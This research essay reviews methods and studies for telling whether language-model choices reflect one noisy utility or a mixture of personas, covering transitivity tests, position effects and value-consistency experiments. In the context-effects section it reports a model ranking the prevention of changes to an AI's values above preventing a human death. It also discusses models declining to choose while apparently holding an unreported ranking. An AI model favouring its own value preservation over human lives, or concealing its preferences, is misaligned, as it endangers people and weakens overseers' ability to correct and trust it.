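Real choices often violate strong stochastic transitivity, but not always because the chooser has conflicting standards. In 1969 Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo showed people pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. When two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, people chose each half the time. They chose a third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the other. Area is a single scale with a correct answer, so the violation must have come from how hard the shapes were to compare. Female túngara frogs also violate strong stochastic transitivity when choosing between recorded mating calls.

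He and Natenzon study a model that allows for such difficulty. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y)),

where F is an increasing function and d measures how different the options are. The measure d must behave like a distance, so two options that are both close to a third cannot be very far from each other. He and Natenzon prove that choices fit this moderate utility model exactly when they satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity. Roughly, this requires the rate for x over z to exceed the smaller of the other two rates, rather than the larger. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that it be at least 50%. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists probit and slips among the special cases of moderate utility.

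The strong condition requires A+ to be chosen over B at least 99% of the time, the moderate one more than 60%, and the weak one at least 50%. The mixture's rate is exactly 60%, which no finite experiment could distinguish from a slightly higher rate that meets the moderate condition. So the raise test can reject one utility with the same noise for every pair, but not one utility with noisier comparisons between unlike options.

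### When A and A+ share their noise

The last possibility is closer to a persona mixture than it looks. Suppose the errors come mostly from a passing mood about law in general, which raises or lowers the utilities of A and A+ together. On average, A's utility is 2.53 units higher than B's, and A+'s is 0.23 units higher than A's. The difference in utility between either legal job and B has a standard deviation of 10. The mood cancels out when A+ is compared with A, so that difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Under a probit model with these numbers, A is chosen over B 60% of the time, A+ over A 99% of the time, and A+ over B 61% of the time.

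This agent has one average utility function and correlated noise. Each mood, together with the remaining errors, gives every option a definite utility, so the correlated noise produces a distribution over utility functions. In a good mood about law, the agent ranks both legal jobs above the clarinet, and in a bad mood it ranks both below. Nearly all the distribution's weight is therefore on the rankings of Persona 1 and Persona 2.

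The distinction between noise and personas is too crude for data about three careers. A mood about law should affect only choices that involve law, but if Persona 1 is a character, its preference for law should come with other preferences, perhaps about where to live or how much risk to take. Useful tests therefore check whether preferences vary together across unrelated questions.

### Triangle inequalities and the linear ordering polytope

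A popular test of random rankings uses only the choice rate for each pair. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z. If the choices come from a fixed distribution of rankings, the rates must therefore satisfy the triangle inequality

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

for every three options.

The condition has a geometric form. Three options make three pairs, so the three rates are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Each ranking is a corner, since it decides every pair with probability 0 or 1. Six of the eight corners are rankings and the other two are cycles. Random rankings can produce exactly the weighted averages of the six ranking corners. The corresponding shape for any number of options is called the linear ordering polytope.

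The triangle inequalities fully describe this polytope for up to five options. With six or more, it has further faces, and nobody has a full list for the general case. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, avoid needing the list by working from the polytope's corners, which are the rankings. Seven options have 5,040 rankings and 21 pairs, and a linear programme checks whether some weighting of the rankings reproduces the choice rates for all 21 pairs. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) also builds its statistical test from the corners.

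Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, compares random rankings with a single utility, and several of Si's examples appear here with one addition, the first row:

| x over y | y over z | x over z | One utility, equal noise | One utility, some pairs harder | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 85% | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 84% | 58% | 61% | Fails | Fits | Fits |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | Fails | Fits | Fails |
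| 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 65% | 65% | 10% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The second row comes from an experiment in which people chose between KitKats, M&M's and fruit snacks. In the fourth row, majorities form a cycle, which three equally common rankings can produce. Such a cycle is the clearest evidence for a mixture that pairwise rates can give, but two personas can never produce one, because the majority choice always follows the persona with more weight unless their weights are equal.

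The polytope test cannot distinguish a persona mixture from one logit utility, because the logit model is itself a random utility model. Drawing the errors once and adding them to the fixed scores gives a ranking, so logit rates always lie inside the polytope. Rates outside it therefore count against both accounts. Si proves a broader result: with up to six options, any population of agents who each have one noisy scale produces rates that a population of error-free rankers could also produce. There are exceptions at seven options, such as an agent that chooses almost evenly between options up to two places apart on its scale and almost always picks the higher one when they are further apart, much like the agent with coarse perception.

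Even as a test of random rankings, the inequality is lenient when there are few options. With three options, the polytope fills two thirds of the cube. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) compares the polytope with an unrestricted model using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, and counts a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence. If every point in the cube is equally likely beforehand, the polytope's factor cannot exceed 1.5 with three options, whatever the data. The paper uses five options, which makes the test stricter.

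Pooling data can also hide violations, a problem Wasson and colleagues trace to the polytope's convexity. The average of two points inside the polytope is always inside, but many pairs of points outside it also have an average inside. Suppose a model's answers form a cycle when the options appear in one order, and the opposite cycle when the order is reversed. Neither pattern fits any distribution of rankings, but their average is 50% for every pair, which fits exactly.

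### Two questions in one conversation

Pairwise choice rates don't show which answers occur together. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, illustrates this with two invented data sets, each with 100 blocks of three questions. The rates are practically the same in both, at about 66%, 66% and 34%, but every block of answers is transitive in one data set and cyclic in the other.

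For a language model, the experimenter can ask about a career and then about where to live. Suppose Persona 1 would choose law and the city, and Persona 2 would choose music and the seaside. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the two accounts predict:

| Answers in one conversation | Persona mixture | One utility, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Law and city | 60% | 36% |
| Law and seaside | 0% | 24% |
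| Music and city | 0% | 24% |
| Music and seaside | 40% | 16% |

Both accounts give 60% for law and 60% for the city. Only the combinations differ.

Personas may slip as well, and Birnbaum estimates how often by asking the same question twice in a block. If p is the probability that the true preference is for A, and e is the slip rate, then:

- A both times: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- B both times: (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²
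- one of each: 2e(1 − e)

With p = 0.6 and e = 0.05, the two answers differ in 9.5% of blocks. If there is only one true preference, for A, then choosing A 60% of the time requires a slip rate of 40%, and the answers differ in 48% of blocks. Under the model, switches from A to B should also be as common as switches from B to A, which can be checked.

Response patterns can reverse a conclusion drawn from pairwise rates alone. In another of Birnbaum's invented data sets, with 200 blocks, the pairwise rates satisfy the triangle inequality, as a mixture of transitive preferences would. But the patterns show that the answers are not independent. A model in which the person has cyclical preferences in 66% of blocks and transitive ones in the rest, with slip rates of about 20%, fits the patterns almost perfectly.

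A language model with no hidden reasoning can carry a persona from one question to the next only through the text, whereas people can carry a mood without expressing it. The test therefore has to put both questions in the same conversation, with the first answer still visible.

The model's next prediction is the same whether it wrote "law" or the experimenter inserted it, because the text is the same. Three probabilities are therefore enough to fill in the whole table: that of "law", that of the city after "law", and that of the city after "music".

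The main difficulty is that earlier answers influence later ones in any language model, and the influence need not involve a persona. A model might repeat the letter it gave last time, or give answers about money that sound consistent. To control for this, the experimenter can label Persona 1's answers "A" on one question and "B" on the other, and choose topics with little in common. Questions on which the personas agree provide another control, because an earlier answer should not affect them. "Law" followed by "city" should also be as common as "city" followed by "law" when the questions are reversed. A model that passes all these checks could still be following some unknown association between law and cities. The case for personas is stronger if we can predict the size of the shift in advance.

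### Predicting unprompted answers from prompted ones

Such a prediction needs a separate measurement of each persona. Suppose a prompt that describes Persona 1 makes the model choose A over B 95% of the time, and a prompt that describes Persona 2 makes it choose A 10% of the time. With no persona prompt, it chooses A 61% of the time. If w is the weight of Persona 1, then

0.61 = 0.95w + 0.10(1 − w),

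so w = 0.6. Now take another pair, for which the prompted rates are 80% and 20%. With the same weight, the unprompted rate should be 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 56%.

A model that averages its personas' utilities would produce a different unprompted rate, because its softmax would average the personas' log odds instead of their probabilities. Under this model, the first pair gives Persona 1 a weight of 0.51, and the unprompted rate on the second pair should be 51%. Distinguishing that from the mixture's 56% takes about 780 trials for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lopsided pairs, where one persona almost always picks the same option, take far fewer trials. If the prompted rates are 99% and 40%, the mixture predicts 75% and the averaging model predicts 90%, so about 45 trials are enough.

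The same numbers also predict the model's later choices in a conversation. After the model chooses A from the first pair, Persona 1's weight should rise from 0.6 to 0.93, and the rate for the second pair should be 76%. If it chooses B instead, the rate should be 25%. Matching both rates is a demanding test because no parameters are left to fit.

The test needs a common weight because, if each question may have its own, any rate between 10% and 95% fits the first pair. With two more personas, one that always picks the first option and one that always picks the second, any data will fit. The general theory of persona mixtures lets the weights depend on the context, including the question, so a failure of the common-weight test would refute only the versions simple enough to make predictions. A reasonable compromise is to allow one weight for each topic, estimate it from some of the topic's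 questions, and test it on the others.

The experimenter may also have chosen the wrong personas. In the first example, an unprompted rate of 98% would fall outside the range between the two personas' rates, so no weight could explain it. A prompted persona may be the Assistant playing a part, with preferences that differ from those of any character in the unprompted mixture. More personas also require more pairs. Estimating the weights of five personas takes at least four pairs, and testing the account takes additional pairs.

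### Offering a "no preference" answer

The tests so far check whether the answers come from a mixture, but not whether the model's preferences are the ones its personas agree on. To test that as well, the experimenter can stop forcing the model to choose.

If the model states a preference only when all its personas agree, it should answer "no preference" for A against B and for A+ against B, but not for A against A+. If it instead draws a persona at random, it should almost never give this answer, since each persona has a strict preference. If the personas do sometimes give it when prompted, the unprompted model's rate should be a weighted average of their rates. For two personas with rates of 5% and 3% and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that average is 4.2%. An unprompted rate of 50% would be hard to explain as a draw from these two personas.

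"No preference" can mean indifference or incomparability, and Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, show how to separate them. They asked people to compare two gambles and say whether they preferred the first, preferred the second, ranked them exactly the same, or did not know how to rank them. The same people also completed a forced-choice version. To detect careless answers, some questions paired a gamble with itself and others paired a gamble with a plainly better one.

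About 39% of participants in the main experiment answered "I don't know" at least once, though such answers came up in only 2–3% of comparisons. These answers tended to come on the same questions where other participants contradicted themselves between the two versions. Researchers could run a similar check on language models. If "I don't know" reflects a missing preference, it should be common where forced answers vary and rare elsewhere.

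Incentives are harder to reproduce with a language model. If an experimenter randomly chooses what people receive whenever they report no preference, some may give that answer because they like randomizing. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used participants' answers to train an algorithm, which then chose for each participant on a new question. Experimenters can't pay a language model in the ordinary sense, but they can let its answers determine which task it does next.

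An Assistant that has learned to sound balanced would also decline to choose. Comparing A with A+ detects an Assistant that declines every choice, but another might decline only when people would find the choice hard. If it picks A 99% of the time when forced to choose, it probably has a ranking that it is not reporting. If its forced choices split 60–40, and the split stays about the same when one option is improved, its reports are more credible.

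If personas have gaps or ties in their own preferences, the analysis is harder because the mixture is no longer over complete, strict rankings. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* studies the polytopes for several of these cases, including semiorders, which describe preferences when small differences go unnoticed.

### The effect of temperature

Temperature acts on the probabilities of the final tokens, whatever produced them, so lowering it does not remove noise and leave the personas. At temperature τ, the odds between two answers are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 0.5, a rate of 60% becomes 69%. Under the mixture, the rates for A against B and A+ against B both change this way, so they remain equal. Under a logit utility, every odds ratio is squared at τ = 0.5, so odds still multiply along a chain. At temperatures near zero, both accounts predict that the model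 always chooses A over B.

Changing the temperature can hide a real mixture. The common-weight equation averages probabilities and holds only at temperature 1. In the earlier example, the rates of 95%, 10% and 61% become 99.7%, 1.2% and 71% at temperature 0.5, which gives Persona 1 a weight of 0.71. The second pair gives 0.63, so the weights no longer match even though the mixture is exact.

### A study, step by step

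1. Write the options and predictions. The study needs pairs from several unrelated topics, each with sweetened options of different sizes, and a few pairs in which one option is plainly better. It should also include identical options under different labels, as Buchanan and Foster do. Any departure from an even split on these measures the effect of position or label. The experimenter should fix the personas and their prompts before seeing any unprompted choices.

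2. Show each pair in both orders. A model that always chooses A when it comes first, and chooses it 20% of the time when it comes second, has an average rate of 60% without any persona having a weight of 0.6. The analysis should estimate the effect of position separately for each order, before any averaging.

3. Paraphrase every question. Song and colleagues presented gambles in six formats, with probabilities as fractions or percentages and prizes written in three ways. A thousand answers to a single wording give a precise rate for that wording and say little about any other. It is usually better to have fifty wordings with twenty answers each.

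4. Run the study with reasoning off and on. With reasoning off, the experimenter can often read the probabilities of the answer tokens directly, which eliminates sampling error. Wasson and colleagues point out that this captures the choice before any deliberation, and that models may reach a different answer after it. With reasoning on, the final token's probability is much less informative, so the experimenter has to sample many complete responses and count the answers.

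5. Use fresh conversations for choice rates and shared ones for correlations. Five options make ten pairs, and a full set of answers can take 1,024 forms. As Regenwetter and colleagues explain, estimating the probability of every form is nearly hopeless, whereas independent answers need only ten rates. In human studies, researchers insert unrelated questions and hope that this makes the answers independent. Separate conversations with a language model guarantee it, provided that nothing carries over between them. The correlation test should use two or three questions at a time, so that there are only four or eight patterns to count.

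6. Choose the sample size for the weakest effect of interest. Ten trials of A+ against B are nearly enough to separate 60% from 99.3%. But if two equally weighted personas differ only slightly, with rates of 70% and 30% on both questions, matching answers occur in 58% of conversations instead of 50%. Detecting that takes about 300 conversations.

7. Compare the accounts on held-out pairs. The candidates should include one logit utility, one utility with correlated noise, and mixtures with common weights. The experimenter fits each to some of the pairs and measures the probability it assigns to choices from the others. Holding out random trials is not enough, because a flexible model can memorize the rate for each pair. If A+ beats B 60% of the time, each held-out trial favours the mixture over the logit utility by a factor of 3.8 on average.

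8. Test the method on simulated data. The experimenter generates choices from each account, with the same questions and sample sizes as the real study, and checks how often the analysis identifies the right one. The simulations should include difficult cases, such as coarse perception, a strong position effect and a persona with a weight of only 0.02.

### Reading a fitted mixture

Even if a mixture does better in the comparison, its components may not be the model's personas. Si notes that a general theorem about convex shapes limits how many types a mixture needs. Six options make 15 pairs, and 16 rankings are always enough to reproduce any rates inside the polytope exactly. A perfect fit with 16 "personas" would therefore not show that the model has 16 personas. The number of components has to be chosen by how well the mixture predicts answers to new questions.

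Different combinations of noise within personas and disagreement between them can produce the same choice rate. If a model chooses A 60% of the time, one persona with weight 0.6 could always choose A while another with weight 0.4 always chooses B. The same rate could also come from personas that choose A 80% and 20% of the time, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Distinguishing these cases requires more than the choice rate for one pair, such as repeated questions in one conversation or separate measurements with persona prompts.

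The most convincing check is to test the method on the language model itself. An experimenter can give the model Persona 1's prompt in 60% of conversations and Persona 2's in the other 40%, remove the prompts from the records, and run the whole analysis. The experimenter can then repeat the analysis on records from a single persona whose choices have been made noisier. If the method cannot distinguish the two sets of records, its results on the unprompted model are very weak evidence.

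## What measurements of language model choices show

Researchers have carried out parts of this programme, mostly to learn whether language models have stable values rather than whether they contain several personas. Their conclusions range from models having coherent utilities to models having hardly any stable ranking of the options. Much of the difference comes from how each study handles the order in which a prompt lists the options.

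### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two actions was morally worse. Each action violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care, and a woman sprays graffiti on the steps of a courthouse, which violates authority. The study had six blocks of seven actions, from the most to the least severe, and showed every pair within a block in both orders. This gave 12 choice sets for each model, or 60 across the five models. Each set contains the model's choice probabilities for all 21 pairs of principles. The researchers read these probabilities from the first token of each answer.

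A set of options fits one order if the options can be ranked so that, in every pair, the model chooses the higher-ranked one at least half the time. The researchers repeated this test with a 90% threshold and also checked whether a fixed mixture of orders could produce the model's choice probabilities.

| Choice sets out of 12 | Fit one order | Fit one order at 90% | Fit a mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
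| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (out of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

The majority choices fit a single ranking in 60% of sets, compared with the 0.24% expected if a coin toss decided the majority choice on each pair. The choices therefore have some structure, but there is little sign that it comes from a mixture. A mixture can produce majority choices that form a cycle, and 24 of the sets had one, but none of those 24 sets fit a mixture. All 13 sets that did fit a mixture also fit a single ranking, so no set needs several rankings to explain it.

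The 47 sets that failed the mixture test are not evidence for a single noisy utility in logit form either, because logit probabilities always fit some mixture of orders. Some of these sets may have failed narrowly, but Wasson and colleagues report only which sets passed, not by how much the others failed. If a model chooses x over y and y over z 99.9% of the time, but x over z only 99% of the time, it breaks the triangle inequality by less than one percentage point. Some of GPT-5.2's sets failed the mixture test even though they fit one order at 90%.

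Reversing the order in which the two actions appeared had a much clearer effect, changing the ranking or the cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. Of the four that did not change, three involved GPT-5.2 and one involved DeepSeek. In eight combinations, the choices fit a single ranking when the actions appeared in one order but not when they were reversed.

Reversing the positions of the actions nearly inverted some rankings. In its first block, Grok ranked the violations, from worst to least bad, as liberty, physical care, fairness, sanctity, emotional care, authority and loyalty. After the reversal, its ranking was the exact opposite, except that emotional care still came above authority. In 20 of the 21 pairs, Grok therefore favoured the action in the same position both times. The reversed set was also the only one of Grok's sets to fit a single order at 90%. Gemini and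 Llama 4 followed position just as closely in their fifth blocks.

A position effect can look like a moral ranking. If a study lists x before y, y before z and x before z, a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank x above y and y above z.

### Why the pooled data look better

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fit both a single order and a mixture of orders, while Llama 4 fit neither. Gemini fit a mixture after averaging, although none of its individual sets did.

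As in the earlier example of opposite cycles, averaging cancels position effects and moves the rates of conflicting choices toward 50%, where they easily fit a mixture. If every rate lies between one third and two thirds, for example, no three options can break the triangle inequality, since the worst case is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Seven options add further conditions, but rates close enough to 50% satisfy those too. The small tendencies that remain after averaging then determine the single order, and no model's pooled choices fit one order at 90%.

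All four models ranked physical care first and loyalty last. This may partly reflect the examples, because people had rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in every block. Wasson and colleagues write that the pooled rankings matched none of the individual ones, but their table shows one exception, GPT-5.2, whose pooled ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth block.

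In an earlier study by members of the same group, Song and colleagues had ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choose between gambles. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors they calculated showed substantial evidence of intransitivity, all from models with chat or instruction training. But they combined the choices from both orders of each pair before testing, which could hide reversals like Grok's. The base models may also have passed because their choices were closer to an even split.

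### One utility with a position bonus

A position effect can also create a cycle when the underlying preferences have none. Suppose a model has fixed scores of 0 for x, 4 for y and 8 for z, and adds 5 to whichever option comes first. At temperature 1, the softmax gives:

| First option | Second option | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| x | y | 73% |
| y | z | 73% |
| x | z | 5% |

The majorities favour x over y, y over z and z over x, although the scores rank z first and x last. Reversing the order within each pair removes the cycle, because the position bonus then always helps the higher-scoring option. Cycles within one presentation order, such as those Wasson and colleagues found, are therefore compatible with a single noisy utility plus a position bonus.

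Averaging the log odds from the two orders removes the bonus. For x against y, the log odds are 1 in one order and −9 in the other, which average to −4, the true difference in score. Wasson and colleagues have published their probabilities, so other researchers could apply this correction within each block. Their own pooling combined different blocks as well as different orders, so it does not show the effect of the correction alone.

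Buchanan and Foster made this correction in their study of investment portfolios, where the position effects were large. When the two options were the same portfolio, Qwen3-8B gave one label more than 99% of the probability on average, which is what a bonus of 5 would produce. Llama-3.1-8B, the least affected model, split its probability about 58 to 42. After the correction, the models' choices were highly consistent. When two comparisons implied a third, Claude 4.5 Haiku made the implied choice 86% of the time, and each of the other eleven models did so at least 95.7% of the time.

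The models also scored well on completeness, which here means only that they answered with one of the listed labels. Llama-3.1-70B scored lowest, at 0.758, because it put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

High transitivity does not rule out a persona mixture here. If personas differ only in how much they dislike risk, the majority agrees with the persona in the middle, so the majority choices are transitive too. The sizes of the score gaps are better evidence on this question. Buchanan and Foster fitted each model with a single utility, expected return minus a penalty for risk. In the seven open-weight models, this utility explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the corrected gaps. With two error-free personas weighted 60–40, by contrast, the gap would be 0.41 for every pair on which they disagreed, however different the portfolios were.

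Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow a utility function they had chosen. The fit rose from 89% to over 99%, which indicates how good a fit to expect when a model is known to have a single utility. Although the original model falls somewhat short of that, one noisy utility with a position bonus is still the best explanation of these portfolio choices.

This account does not easily explain the result of another of their tests, in which they added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the original two. Under a logit utility, this should not affect the odds between the original portfolios. The odds should also stay the same under a mixture with fixed weights if every persona dislikes risk, because none of them would choose the new option. But the odds changed in every model. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4, which corresponds to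 a change in the odds by a factor of about 15, to 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

Buchanan and Foster write that these failures vary strongly with position bias. But the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24 across the twelve models in their table, so the menu probably affects choices in other ways too. These menu effects matter for the raise test because it multiplies odds from separate questions. If the odds were wrong by a factor of 15, one noisy utility might predict that A+ beats B 91% of the time instead of 99.3%, which would still be far above the mixture's 60%.

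### Small improvements

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for a single utility. The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of about 500 and asked them to choose one from each pair. They then fitted an average utility and a noise level to each outcome. The fit was better for larger models, which also gave more decisive answers. The researchers treated this decisiveness as a form of completeness.

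Decisiveness has other possible explanations. A mixture in which one persona has 99% of the weight will give decisive answers, and so will a model that cannot compare two options but follows a consistent rule for answering. The fitting method also treats any remaining inconsistency as random variation, so it would count disagreement among personas as noise.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested these conclusions by making small improvements to outcomes. They took 100 of the outcomes and built a "ladder" of seven versions for each, from worst to best. One ladder describes ten minutes of happiness, ranging from a faint flicker of contentment to the greatest happiness of a person's life. Sixteen model configurations compared each version with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. Fifteen of them also compared the versions with one another.

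On average, the models chose the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time. But when a model chose between a fixed alternative and each version on a ladder running from worst to best, its rate of choosing the ladder version rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of cases. For example, when the alternative was saving an alligator, GLM-4.5-Hybrid chose ordinary happiness less often than mild happiness.

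A drop like this is hard to explain with either a single noisy utility or a persona mixture with fixed weights. An improvement should make an option more likely to win under a single utility, and it should not make the option less likely to win under a mixture if every persona agrees that it is an improvement. The drop must come from something that changes with the wording, such as the personas' weights or how the model interprets the option.

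The base version of GLM-4.5 passed the test 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the post-trained version without reasoning. *Incoherent Values?*, the web summary from the researchers' lab, MINT, calls this strong support for the view that base models are superpositions of many personas. But a fixed mixture of personas would pass the test if the personas agreed about the ladder.

The two GLM scores are also hard to compare. The researchers read the base model's probabilities directly, so even a drop from 50.1% to 50.0% counts as a failure. They sampled the post-trained model's answers at temperature 0, where repeated answers are usually the same, so neighbouring versions can easily tie, and a tie counts as a pass. On a measure that tolerates small drops, the base model scored slightly better than the post-trained one (0.964 against 0.957).

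Because ties count as passes, a model that always chooses the fixed alternative gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its average curve was notably flat. Improvements had little effect on its choices against the fixed alternatives, even though it chose the better of two versions 98% of the time. This resembles the child who prefers the better bicycle but still cannot choose between it and the pony. The flat curve could also mean that many of the alternatives were far better or far worse than anything on the ladder.

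Repeating the comparisons at temperature 1 would allow the raise test, which could help distinguish these explanations.

Ajavi and colleagues did not find the steady improvement with size that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of the time. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

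Scores were especially low for religion and personal freedom, which Ajavi and colleagues attribute to disagreement in the training data. That explanation would fit a mixture of people with different values. But the study had only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so the low scores may come from those particular examples.

### The task around the question

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models answer the same choice questions while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no surrounding task.

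In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on matters such as which had cooler people or a higher life expectancy. Each test compared one model's choices in two contexts, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the tests. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B alone was also 37%, but it was 10% when the researchers reworded the questions instead of changing the context, and 5% when they changed the temperature.

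The other experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money, animals saved and an AI avoiding changes to its values. The overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions in school essays, for two regions in video scripts, and for none in the other contexts.

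The relative size of utilities also changed between contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in the context where it was highest as in the one where it was lowest. Chance would account for part of this figure, because it compares the largest and smallest of five estimates. The figure also depends on setting the utility of "no change" to zero, which produces extreme ratios when an outcome's utility is close to zero.

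These results count against a single utility whose errors are unrelated to the task. Compared with their own average rankings, all five models placed countries in the Global South higher in video scripts and countries in the Global North higher when given no task. Personas whose weights depend on the context could produce this pattern, as could one Assistant that adjusts its answers to its readers. The video script also requires the model to speak as the user, which is close to prompting a persona. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's own preferences change or only its guesses about what users expect.

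Requiring unanimity across the five contexts would keep stable comparisons, such as saving a life over receiving money, and leave out many comparisons between saving different kinds of animals. The model could still have a preference about the omitted comparisons within any one context.

### Declining to choose

If a model stated a preference only when all its personas agreed, it should often decline to choose on divisive questions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and nine post-trained models answered such questions. Each scenario described two patients who needed the same kidney and might differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

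When the choices included flipping a coin, people chose it in a wide range of scenarios, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though still much less often than people did. The models remained decisive when the researchers replaced the coin with answers such as "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

The choices without a coin were also very uniform. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, but eight of the models did so only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. If a model drew on two personas with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and they disagreed in a quarter of the scenarios, it would make the less popular choice 10% of the time, more often than any of these models did. This is better evidence for a settled ranking than for unanimity or a broad mixture, at least for post-trained models on this topic. In a related experiment,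 the two DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, whatever the patients' health and drinking habits.

The coin result alone is weaker evidence, because people may also rarely decline to choose. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment with gambles, they declined in 2–3% of comparisons. Flipping a coin also differs from saying "I don't know", since someone who considers two patients equally deserving might choose the coin.

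A model can also learn to decline to choose without learning when to do so. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on people's decisions, and the models began to flip coins often. But more than 60% of these flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models recognise gaps in someone else's preferences. The prompt listed an agent's preferences, which left some questions without a definite answer. For instance, if the agent prefers a to b and a to c, nothing follows about b and c. Four models did much worse on these questions than on ones with a definite answer. When asked to compare two bundles, neither of which was better item by item, they nearly always chose the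 one with the agent's favourite item, even if that bundle contained nothing else and the other contained 20 items.

In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, offering the answer "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise missing comparisons, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that answer even when the prompt gave enough information to decide. The study did not measure the models' own preferences, but its results confirm the need for control questions with a clear answer, such as A against A+.

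### Answers within one conversation

A persona mixture should make answers to unrelated questions vary together, but few of these studies could detect that. Buchanan and Foster used a separate session for every question. Dickerson and colleagues presented all 14 scenarios in one conversation and repeated the conversation 60 times with each model. Their records could be used to check whether the rare minority choices tend to come from the same runs. But every scenario involved the same few attributes, so a simple rule about age or drinking could produce that pattern without a broader persona.

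Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) examined a wider range of values in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* Among people, some values tend to go together and others tend to conflict. People who care a great deal about helping others, for example, usually care less about having power. The researchers gave language models a questionnaire about values and compared the correlations among their answers with those found in people. How well the correlations matched depended on the prompt, and the match was close when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who held a particular value.

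This supports the idea that a prompted persona can have a coherent set of values. It is weaker evidence about an unprompted model, because the prompt had already selected the persona.
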